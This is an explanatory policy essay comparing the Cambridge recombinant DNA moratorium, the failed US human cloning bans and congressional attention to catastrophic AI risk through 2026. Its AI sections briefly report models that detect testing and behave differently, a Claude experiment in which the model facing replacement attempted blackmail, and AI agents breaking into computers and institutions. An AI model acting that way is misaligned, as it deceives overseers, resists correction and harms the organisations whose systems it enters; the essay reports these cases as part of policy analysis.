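Harvard University planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a critical article in a local weekly helped bring the plan to the city council's attention. After two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban recombinant DNA research from the city.

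The council also set up a review board of residents, including a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None of them had done biological research. Cambridge Day reports that they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with some additions. The halt ended in February 1977, after about seven months, when the council passed an ordinance based on the board's report. Even Vellucci voted for it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

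The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city who did this research. It also required laboratories to train staff, write a safety manual and monitor whether the bacteria escaped or survived. A new city committee could inspect them. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to state that no federal, state or local proposal of the 1970s became law. When companies began to plan manufacturing, the council reconvened the review board and then extended the city's rules. "You cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves," said councillor Sandra Graham, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Companies still came to Cambridge, which is now one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

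Cambridge moved from suppression to safety regulation. The halt gave the council time to get advice from people who had no stake in the research, and the NIH guidelines gave the review board a text to adapt. Without them, seven months would probably not have been enough.

### The bills in Congress

According to *Germ Line Gene Editing*, Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. His 1975 bill to create a study commission failed. By early 1977, however, almost all observers expected some federal law and were arguing mainly about how strict it should be (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977).

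English counts twelve bills that year, of which only Kennedy's and one by Representative Paul Rogers of Florida received serious attention. In 1978 Rogers and Harley Staggers, who chaired the House commerce committee, proposed a simpler temporary measure. *The Recombinant DNA Act* (Zimmerman, 1978) explained it for Rogers's subcommittee.

| Bill | Who would regulate | What it would have required | Fine per violation | Stricter local rules |
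|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, S. 1217 (1977) | A new federal commission of eleven members | Licences and inspections, with the NIH guidelines as the initial minimum | Up to $10,000 | Allowed if the commission granted a waiver |
| Rogers, H.R. 7897 (1977) | Local committees under the federal health secretary | Licences, with compliance with the NIH guidelines for the first 18 months | Up to $5,000 | Allowed if the secretary granted an exemption |
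| Staggers and Rogers (1978) | The federal health secretary | NIH guidelines for all public and private work for two years, with inspections | $5,000 | Allowed only if necessary to protect health or the environment |

Support for the 1977 bills weakened as scientists lowered their estimates of the danger. In 1974 Curtiss had argued for tighter restrictions in a 16-page memorandum. In April 1977 he told the director of NIH that he had reluctantly concluded that putting foreign DNA into certain weakened bacteria posed no danger to people except in very special circumstances. For an accident to cause disease, the bacteria would have to survive outside the laboratory, enter someone's body, reach the bowel alive, multiply there or pass on their genes, and then release enough of a harmful product to do damage. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that there was no serious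 danger of the standard laboratory strain becoming an epidemic pathogen. Cohen reported results suggesting that recombinant DNA research might not produce novel organisms.

Scientists used these findings to lobby against the bills. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* describes a letter to Congress in which 137 delegates to a scientific conference opposed Kennedy's bill. In September 1977 Kennedy withdrew his support for it, citing the changing data and the emotional atmosphere, and proposed extending the guidelines to everyone for one year and creating a study commission. The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill of its own. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts that Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it after Norton Zinder, another signatory of the 1974 letter, lobbied against it.

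But lower estimates of the hazard cannot explain why the 1978 bill also failed. Zimmerman wrote that the relevant subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists had always agreed that the guidelines were sound and should apply outside NIH-funded work. He blamed the failures of 1977 on scientists who misunderstood administrative law and on the many amendments about procedure. He was a congressional staff member defending a bill, so his view of the scientists may be unfair. But Fredrickson, who had strong reason to protect research from Congress, also endorsed the 1978 bill.

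The main dispute in 1978 was over preemption, or whether federal law would override stricter local rules. After the Cambridge moratorium, Harvard wanted one national standard. It joined two other universities in a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities, according to Chira in *Red Tape and DNA*. A congressional aide quoted in *Playing to Win* called the House bill "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". Kennedy defended the right of cities to set stricter rules, and aides expected his version to fail in the Senate without preemption. The House commerce committee approved the House bill in March, but it never became law. Xconomy also blames animosity between the two House chairmen for the federal legislation's collapse.

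Universities faced most of the direct cost of regulation and organised quickly, as Wilson's theory predicts. Harvard, however, lobbied for a federal law that would protect it from local ones. Neither side had to compromise, because the NIH guidelines already covered most of the research and would stay in force if Congress did nothing. The guidelines probably did as much to stop the 1978 bill as any argument about safety.

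### Whether self-regulation worked

The National Library of Medicine concludes that the guidelines avoided potential problems while leaving researchers as free as possible. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH advisory committee, agrees in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir and estimates that the process set research back by two or three years at most. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that people who use insulin, which engineered microbes now make, should be grateful for Asilomar as well as for genetic engineering. On this view, legislators were right to wait. A statute written in 1977 might have made rules based on exaggerated fears hard to change, whereas NIH could relax its rules as evidence arrived. Collingridge recommended correctable decisions of this kind, although Walters notes that the 1976 guidelines had no clear revision procedure,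 and NIH did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978.

Fredrickson does not accept the absence of a disaster as evidence for this view. He thinks the conference has to be judged on what people knew in 1975, when they could not rule out the danger.

Critics object to who made the decisions and how narrowly they defined the problem. Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge review board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that scientists turned a broad social question into a technical one about laboratory safety. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright stressed how scientific and commercial interests influenced the rules and their later relaxation. The organisers of Asilomar left out human genetic engineering and deliberate misuse. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), said the conference dealt with "the means, not the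 ends". Science for the People, a group of critical scientists and activists, demanded public participation in an open letter to the participants, but the participants never formally discussed it. NIH also funded the research it regulated, which English considered a conflict of interest.

The hardest part of the outcome to defend is that Congress did not extend the rules to private companies, though nearly everyone involved had agreed that it should. From 1980, firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals to the NIH committee, and no known epidemic resulted. Kennedy's retreat in 1977 was a reasonable response to new evidence, but the failure to cover companies looks more like ordinary neglect.

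The disagreement was still unresolved when scientists and historians returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Luis Campos, the historian who led the planning, described three rival accounts of the 1975 conference: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and a self-serving attempt to avoid oversight. An essay that the Center for Genetics and Society republished for the anniversary argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them.

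### How far the precedent applies to AI

AI researchers have invoked this precedent. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference at the same site and published the Asilomar AI Principles. But self-regulation had advantages in the 1970s that it lacks for frontier AI.

Walters attributes much of the guidelines' success to federal funding. The government funded most recombinant DNA research, so a scientist who ignored the rules could lose a grant. Private companies fund most frontier AI development, so no agency can restrain them by withholding grants. The voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in 2026 has no comparable sanction. Biomedical research has since shifted toward private funding as well. Walters reports that US industry spending on health research tripled between 1986 and 1995, from $6.2 billion to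 $18.6 billion, and overtook federal spending.

Biologists could also test much of what they feared, for example by measuring how long a weakened strain survived or by feeding it to animals. The results applied to every laboratory that used the strain. Even so, the rules restricted some of the experiments that would have shown whether the rules were necessary. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models within months, so a reassuring test of one model is weak evidence about the next. Unlike bacteria, some models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do.

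The pause of 1974 covered two types of experiment, lasted seven months and involved a small group of researchers who mostly knew one another. Competition caused resentment even though there were no products to sell yet. In the spring of 1977, soon after the Cambridge moratorium ended, researchers at the University of California made a discovery that workers in a Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued if the city had not stopped them. When the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the leading companies carried on. Biologists in 1974 also had a reason to trust one another, because academic scientists gain little from a result they cannot publish, and publication would have exposed anyone who had broken the pause. An AI company can train a model in secret and profit from it without disclosing its methods.

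## The failed federal ban on human cloning

Twenty years after Congress let its recombinant DNA bills die, it took up human cloning, a use of biotechnology that almost nobody defended. In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep. They had taken the nucleus out of a sheep's egg, replaced it with the nucleus of a cell from another sheep's udder, and placed the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. Their 277 attempts produced one lamb, Dolly.

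Dolly harmed nobody, but people immediately asked whether the method would work in humans. In a CNN/Time poll, 89% of Americans called cloning humans morally unacceptable, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. BioCentury's *Drawing the line at humans* (1997) reported that Senator Christopher Bond of Missouri introduced a bill within days to ban federal funding of human cloning. On 4 March President Bill Clinton banned such funding himself and asked private companies to refrain from human cloning. His bioethics commission then recommended that Congress prohibit anyone from trying to create a child by cloning, and review the law after three to five years.

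### One method with two uses

Cloning to produce a child and cloning for research begin the same way. A scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of a body cell, and the egg starts to divide. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then place the embryo in a woman's uterus. In research cloning, which its supporters often call therapeutic cloning, scientists take the embryo apart after about five days to obtain stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue. If the nucleus came from a patient, the patient's immune system should accept the tissue.

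People who regarded an embryo as a human life objected at least as strongly to research cloning, because it always destroys the embryo. Scientists and patients' groups hoped research cloning would lead to treatments for diabetes and Parkinson's disease. Legislators could therefore choose between a total ban, which would prohibit making a cloned embryo for any purpose, and a partial ban, which would prohibit only using one to start a pregnancy.

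Senators introduced both kinds of bill in February 1998, a month after Richard Seed, a Chicago scientist, said he intended to clone a human being. Bond and two other Republicans, Bill Frist and the majority leader Trent Lott, proposed the total ban. Dianne Feinstein of California and Edward Kennedy, who had tried to regulate recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, proposed the partial one. Lott brought the total ban to the floor about a week later, and Feinstein filibustered it. The vote to end debate failed 42 to 54, with 60 votes needed. Kennedy told the Senate that no reputable scientist wanted to clone people, so there was "absolutely no need to act tomorrow".

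His own bill died in committee. The biotechnology industry officially supported it but did nothing to get it passed once the total ban had failed, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. Feinstein's office blamed the committee's leadership for not calling a vote. Both explanations may be true, because Republicans controlled the committee and the industry had no reason to press them for a vote. The industry's trade association spent more than $1.6 million on lobbying between July 1997 and December 1998, and cloning was one of the main subjects.

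### Two House votes and a deadlocked Senate

Congress returned to the subject after two teams announced around the beginning of 2001 that they would try to clone people. Representative Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, proposed a total ban with up to ten years in prison. It would also have prohibited importing any product derived from a cloned embryo, so Americans could not have used treatments that foreign laboratories developed from them. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed a ten-year ban on only reproductive cloning. His version would have required anyone cloning embryos for research to notify the federal government.

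On 31 July 2001 the House rejected Greenwood's substitute by 249 votes to 178, as Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 300* (2001) records, and then passed Weldon's bill by 265 to 162. On 27 February 2003 it again rejected the partial ban, by 231 to 174, and passed the total ban, by 241 to 155. The Senate voted on neither bill.

In early 2002 President George W. Bush supported the total ban, and it seemed likely to become law. Biotechnology lobbyists, scientific societies and patients' groups then organised against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Cloning Receives a Makeover* describes how they replaced the word "cloning" with "nuclear transplantation" or "regenerative medicine". They placed more than 30 opinion pieces in newspapers, and the actors Michael J. Fox and Christopher Reeve testified against the ban. Supporters of the ban warned of "human embryo farms". In Wilson's terms, the total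 ban would have concentrated its costs on companies and scientists, but the patients made the opposition far more sympathetic than an industry defending its profits would have been.

By June, Sam Brownback, the Kansas Republican who led the Senate campaign for a total ban, had 42 supporters. Tom Daschle, now the majority leader, claimed nearly 60 for a partial ban. His figure may have been too high, since he favoured research cloning and the New York Times counted about a dozen undecided senators. Neither side could be sure of 60 votes.

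Compromise was difficult because opponents of embryo research did not think the partial ban gave them part of what they wanted. The National Right to Life Committee's *NRLC Urges Senators to Oppose S. 2439* (2002) called it "far worse than no legislation at all" and threatened to count even a procedural vote for it against a senator. Catholic bishops took the same position in the USCCB's *Letter to Senate on the Harkin/Feinstein Cloning Bill (S. 2439)* (2002), arguing that Congress would be defining for the first time a class of unborn humans whom the law required someone to destroy. Weldon also had a practical objection, quoted by VOA, that once laboratories were producing large numbers of cloned embryos, a rogue doctor would eventually implant one in private.

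The table ranks the three possible outcomes for each group, with 1 as its first choice.

| Group | Total ban | Partial ban | No law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of embryo research | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Senators who supported research cloning | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Biotechnology industry, about 2000 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Legislators who mainly wanted to prevent cloned births | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 |

The industry's ranking is based on its association's statement to the Center for Public Integrity that it opposed human cloning but did not favour any legislation, though it preferred the Feinstein-Kennedy bill to the Republican one. The first two groups wanted opposite things but shared a second choice, no legislation, which required no votes.

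Legislators in the last row could have broken the deadlock. At least eight House members voted for both bills in 2001, because the two bills received 443 "yes" votes in total and the House has only 435 members. Brownback evidently thought the Senate had some such legislators too. Daschle offered to hold the vote on the total ban first, but Brownback refused because he feared that if his bill failed, its supporters would turn to the partial ban to pass something, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*. He offered to accept the order if senators could amend the partial ban, but Daschle refused.

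A partial ban would probably not have become law even with 60 votes in the Senate. NRL News' *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning* reported that the House had rejected one by 71 votes and that the health secretary said he would recommend a veto of any bill that allowed research cloning. Overriding a veto in the House takes 290 votes if every member votes, and Greenwood's partial ban never got more than 178.

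In July 2002 all members of the President's Council on Bioethics opposed reproductive cloning, and they voted 10 to 7 for a compromise on research cloning, a four-year moratorium. Three weeks earlier, nine of the 17 had favoured allowing the research under regulation, but two of them switched to the moratorium to give the country more time to discuss the research. Congress did not adopt the moratorium either. The Center for Public Integrity counted 44 cloning bills after Dolly, most of which followed news of a scientific breakthrough or a doubtful claim of success. KCUR (2013) reported that none had become law.

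### Britain and the United Nations

Britain had largely settled its argument over embryo research before Dolly. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 allowed research on embryos up to 14 days old, made unlicensed research a crime, and created an authority to issue licences. In December 2000 the House of Commons voted 366 to 174 to add research on serious diseases to the permitted purposes.

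The system nearly failed in November 2001, when an anti-abortion group persuaded the High Court that the 1990 act did not cover embryos made without fertilisation. The ruling left both kinds of cloning unregulated. Parliament responded within three weeks by passing the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made placing such an embryo in a woman punishable by up to ten years in prison. An appeal court restored the authority's power over research cloning two months later. In August 2004 the authority gave a team at the University of Newcastle permission to clone embryos for research, and by May 2005 the team had produced one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006).

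Britain thus had the kind of partial ban proposed in America, along with a regulator. British opponents of embryo research were just as unhappy with the outcome, but they could not filibuster. The licensing system also made a narrow ban easier to accept, because members of Parliament could prohibit reproductive cloning without leaving cloning for research unsupervised.

The American deadlock recurred at the United Nations, where a majority could not bind a dissenting country. France and Germany had proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but other countries wanted it to cover cloning for research as well. In November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration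 that called on members to prohibit all forms of human cloning that were incompatible with human dignity. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005), so fewer than half of the members voted for the declaration. The United States voted for it and Britain against.

### What filled the gap in the United States

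By April 2006 thirteen states had banned reproductive cloning, and six of those had also banned research cloning. The New Atlantis' *Appendix* gives a later count of seven states with total bans and ten with partial ones. Iowa had moved from a total ban to a partial one. The other states had no ban, so a cloner could have gone to one of them.

Congress did restrict federal funding. Since 1996 it had attached a rider to the health department's annual budget that barred spending on research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. The rider passed despite the deadlock because the department needed the budget bill to operate. But it did not apply to private money, and in November 2001 Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, announced that it had cloned human embryos.

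The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, said it already had authority over attempts to clone people. It told researchers in March 2001 that they would need its permission, as they would to test a new drug. Some legal scholars doubted that a cloned embryo could be a drug. "It is not food, and it is not drug," a cell biologist told the Center for Public Integrity. The FDA could also consider only safety and effectiveness, so it would have had no grounds to object if cloning became safe. Its claim of authority may still have had some effect. In April 2001 the FDA investigated a West Virginia laboratory belonging to Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, and the laboratory closed soon afterwards.

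Universities relied mainly on their own committees. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, published voluntary guidelines in 2005 that called for local oversight committees and a 14-day limit on growing embryos. A Harvard team that wanted to clone embryos for research spent more than two and a half years getting approval from eight boards and committees at five institutions, all of which a private company could have skipped.

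### Did the missing law matter?

The deadlock did no obvious harm. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Clonaid announced one in December 2002 but never released the genetic tests it had promised. Most scientists thought reproductive cloning far too dangerous to try, because so many cloned animals died before or soon after birth. Researchers also benefited from the lack of a statute. Russo's *Stem cell research climate* reported that speakers at an industry conference considered the United States a viable and sometimes preferable place for research cloning because of the stalemate. In 2013, scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, work that Weldon's bill would have made a federal crime.

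This is a good argument against the total ban, but a weaker one against having any law. No cloned children have been born largely because the technique is difficult, and Congress could not have known in 1998 how long it would stay difficult. The research also put women at risk, because they took hormones to produce extra eggs, which in rare cases cause a fatal reaction. Advanced Cell Technology paid its egg donors $3,000 to $5,000, and no federal statute on cloning set conditions for such payments. In South Korea, junior scientists secretly supplied eggs to the laboratory where they worked, which was run by Woo Suk Hwang, who fabricated his celebrated results on cloned stem cells.

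Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist on the President's Council, thought that bans were the wrong tool for many future biotechnologies and that Congress should delegate decisions to a regulator. In The American Interest's *Beyond Bioethics* (2006), he argued that the existing patchwork was inadequate and called for a new federal agency to oversee reproductive medicine. On this reading, the quarrel over a total ban kept the country from getting a licensing system like Britain's. Reason's *Medievalizing Biotech Regulation* disputes his claim that such licensing had put Britain ahead in stem cell research, and cites complaints that the British authority was too bureaucratic.

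Fukuyama was right about what was missing, but the dispute over cloning explains only part of its absence. The main partial bans would not have created a licensing agency. The version that Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah introduced in 2005 came closest to safety regulation, with ethical review, informed consent, a 14-day limit and fines of up to $250,000, but it relied on existing research rules. The United States had also failed to license fertility clinics in the two decades between the first test-tube baby and Dolly. A federal licence for embryo research would have implied that the research was acceptable, and opponents of abortion would have resisted that even without the dispute over cloning. The deadlock more plausibly prevented a modest law with enforceable conditions on private laboratories.

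### How far the case applies to AI

The preference table could apply to any technology whose dangerous and valuable uses begin the same way. Developers train helpful and dangerous AI models with much the same methods, so a law that stops the training of dangerous models may also stop the training of helpful ones. People who want to ban superintelligence may come to see a licensing bill as permission to build it, much as the bishops saw the partial ban. Companies that prefer no law can then support the weaker bill just long enough to defeat the stronger one.

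Weldon's argument about enforcement is more persuasive for AI than it was for cloning, because someone who steals a trained model can copy it in hours. A rogue doctor trying to clone a person would have needed an embryo, a woman willing to carry it and nine months, and would probably have failed.

But the cloning dispute was in one respect harder to settle than the dispute over AI, because its two sides disagreed about whether an embryo has the moral standing of a person, which no experiment or compromise on wording could resolve. Disagreement about AI is largely about how likely a catastrophe is, and two legislators who put the chance at 1% and 10% could both vote for audits. The parties' positions on AI are also much less fixed than their positions on abortion, which they have had decades to form.

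Human cloning and AI differ most in what happens when no law passes. Hardly anyone was trying to clone a child, and those who did try had little money and no proven method. Sixteen years passed between Dolly and the first stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Leading AI companies have customers, large budgets and competitors, and they release new models every few months.

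## How much attention legislators have paid to catastrophic AI risk

Congress has taken up AI far more often than it took up cloning. Its members introduced 181 AI bills in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Legislators have not neglected AI, but it is harder to tell whether they have neglected catastrophic risk, because almost everyone who counts bills and speeches treats AI as a single subject. A bill against faked pornography counts the same as a bill about models that might escape from their developers.

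### Counts of bills, laws and mentions

Many of the counts come from the AI Index, a yearly compilation by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The 2025 edition's chapter *Policy and Governance* counts mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. The *AI Index Report 2026* covers laws passed and witnesses at hearings. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislatures, also covers bills that never passed.

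| What the source counts | Earlier year | Later year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 75 countries | 1,557 (2023) | 1,889 (2024) | Stanford HAI |
| AI bills introduced in the US Congress | 88 (2022) | 181 (2023) | Hatz and colleagues |
| Witnesses on AI at congressional hearings | 5 (2017) | 102 (2025) | Stanford HAI |
| AI bills introduced in US states | 634 (2024) | 1,208 (2025) | MultiState |
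| AI laws passed by US states | 99 (2024) | 144 (2025) | MultiState |
| AI laws passed by US states, Stanford's count | 131 (2024) | 150 (2025) | Stanford HAI |

Every row shows growth, but the last two differ on how much. State lawmaking on AI grew by 45% in 2025 on MultiState's figures and by 15% on Stanford's, which come from two successive editions. The gap is wider for 2023, when Stanford HAI found 49 state AI laws, while Hatz and colleagues cite a count of 14. The sources evidently define an AI law differently. The worldwide total of 1,889 mentions also looks less impressive as an average, which is about 25 for each of the 75 countries over the whole year.

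None of these series counts catastrophic risk separately. Congress passed 25 AI-related laws from 2016 to 2025, more than any other national legislature in the G20, but the one Stanford HAI highlights from 2025 is the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent. The state laws it highlights include a Utah act on mental health chatbots and a Montana act protecting the right to use computers. California's law on frontier models, which does address catastrophic risk, counts as one of the 20 AI laws the state passed in 2025. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

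In 2025, 37% of the witnesses came from industry, more than from any other group, and 15% were academics, which gives some indication of where legislators get their information. Companies have an interest in how Congress sees their products, though they also know things about frontier models that nobody else does.

### Members who have spoken about it

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is the closest thing to a count of how many members of Congress have paid attention to catastrophic AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and many researchers regard it as the last stage before superintelligence. The post used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much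 they worried about a danger to humanity, and how much they thought about competition with China.

The search found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members. The post names 21 members, roughly 4% of Congress, who seemed to take AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. By the post's labels, 14 of them had shown at least some concern about safety, including nine of the Democrats but only four of the Republicans. The other seven, six of them Republicans, mostly wanted to beat China to the technology.

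These numbers are rough. The author checked the quotations and found few errors, but calls the scores noisy. Some labels are generous. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was included for saying that AI would be "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which doesn't show any awareness of AGI. Some members may also worry in private but say nothing publicly. And because Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from the autumn of 2025, the search probably missed whatever members said after AI agents broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026.

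Three of the most worried members have technical training. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Beyer has argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity is too large to ignore. As with Field's survey of AI researchers, it is unclear whether the knowledge came before the concern.

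Politicians can also invoke catastrophe to argue about something else. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, collects politicians' warnings. One is from Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, who vowed not to vote for "skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. She was objecting to a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and her stated reason was states' rights.

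### Hearings from 2023 to 2026

The Senate held its best-known early hearing on AI in May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman told a Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models and test whether they could copy themselves and escape. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to propose rules on that basis. Most of the other questions were about more immediate problems, such as elections, copyright and jobs.

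Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, then organised three closed briefings for all senators and nine closed meetings with outside experts, called the AI Insight Forums, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. One forum in December 2023 discussed doomsday scenarios. But Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, tried to raise superintelligence at the forum he attended, and a fellow speaker advised against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research and left any safety rules to the committees.

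Congress heard from 102 witnesses on AI in 2025, so Raw Story can't be right that it paid little attention to AI until Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos in 2026. The claim is closer to right about catastrophic risk, but a House committee on competition with China gave that some attention at a hearing on 25 June 2025.

In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, four of the fourteen members who questioned the witnesses talked about AI systems acting outside human control. The witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst.

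Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of a rogue AI army and announced a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, facing replacement, tried to blackmail the person responsible. Clark told him not to worry, because companies do this research and publish it. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had spent most of her five minutes on agency budgets and power grids, so she asked for the answer in writing.

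The fourth was Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who later co-wrote the "kill switch" bill. He observed that AI would soon conduct its own research, "in ways sometimes that we can't control", and asked how the United States could best harness this while keeping China from doing the same. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of an AI policy newsletter, reported this as a question about the risks of automated AI research, though Clark and Beall were the ones who argued against letting AI design its successors. Clark pointed out that nobody should want a model that occasionally resorts to blackmail designing its own successor, and Beall called self-designing AI a red line. Moran then agreed with Beall.

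Transformer wrote that the members' awareness of AGI "would have been unthinkable just months ago". The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, was also encouraged but noted that most of the talk was about beating China. He criticised Clark for reassuring people when Clark could have alarmed them. The transcript shows both the awareness of AGI and the focus on China. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, also spoke of superintelligence, but as a prize that would make the first country to reach it the superpower of the century. The focus on China is unsurprising, since the hearing was held by a committee on China and subtitled *Why U.S. AI Must Lead*.

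Beall and Clark both linked weak early regulation to later overreaction. When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about stopping states from regulating AI, Beall compared AI to nuclear energy. In his view, lax rules had allowed a nuclear accident, which led to such heavy regulation that the country lost much of the technology. Clark likewise expected "extreme overregulation" if an accident happened before Congress had passed a federal framework. Yet when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory outside verification, Clark said it was too early because nobody had agreed on the tests, which he wanted within a year.

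In April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with executives, academics and policy analysts. The news report *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes the issues members raised there, and the table compares them with those members raised in June 2025.

| Subject | Hearing, June 2025 | Roundtable, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control or human destruction | Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda, Moran | Crane |
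| Competition with China | Most of the 14 | Only in passing |
| Military use of AI | Krishnamoorthi, Moulton, Nunn | McGuire, Ansari |
| Jobs | Brown, Khanna, Tokuda | Nobody quoted |
| Electricity | Torres, Tokuda, Moran | Ansari |
| Chatbots, propaganda or faked images | Krishnamoorthi, Carson | Walkinshaw, Timmons |

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but urged the government to fund serious safety research. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared instead that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he did not "have faith in this institution" to set guardrails in time.

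The drop from four named members in 2025 to one in 2026 does not show that concern was falling, because a transcript includes everything while a reporter selects quotes, and the two groups of members were different. The setting did change. The 2025 hearing was about China and reached loss of control only indirectly, whereas in 2026 members who had come to discuss AI and American power ended up worrying openly about Mythos and its ability to break into banks and government agencies.

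Interest broadened after that. In June 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the Trump administration to take account of AI that improves itself without human intervention as part of voluntary testing, but he did not demand binding rules (Bloomberg Law, *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says*, 2026). The summer's cyberattacks then made loss of control a subject of ordinary legislative bargaining, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

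In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus led by Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it has more than two dozen members, or about 6% of the House. The caucus plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions, so that Congress hears from someone other than the company involved. But members give up very little by joining, and a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor.

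### What officials tell researchers

Surveys reach a wider group than hearings, which attract members who are already interested, but the best available survey covers local government. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds.

Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about six points. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's long-term effect. In 2022, 37% expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In 2023, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one.

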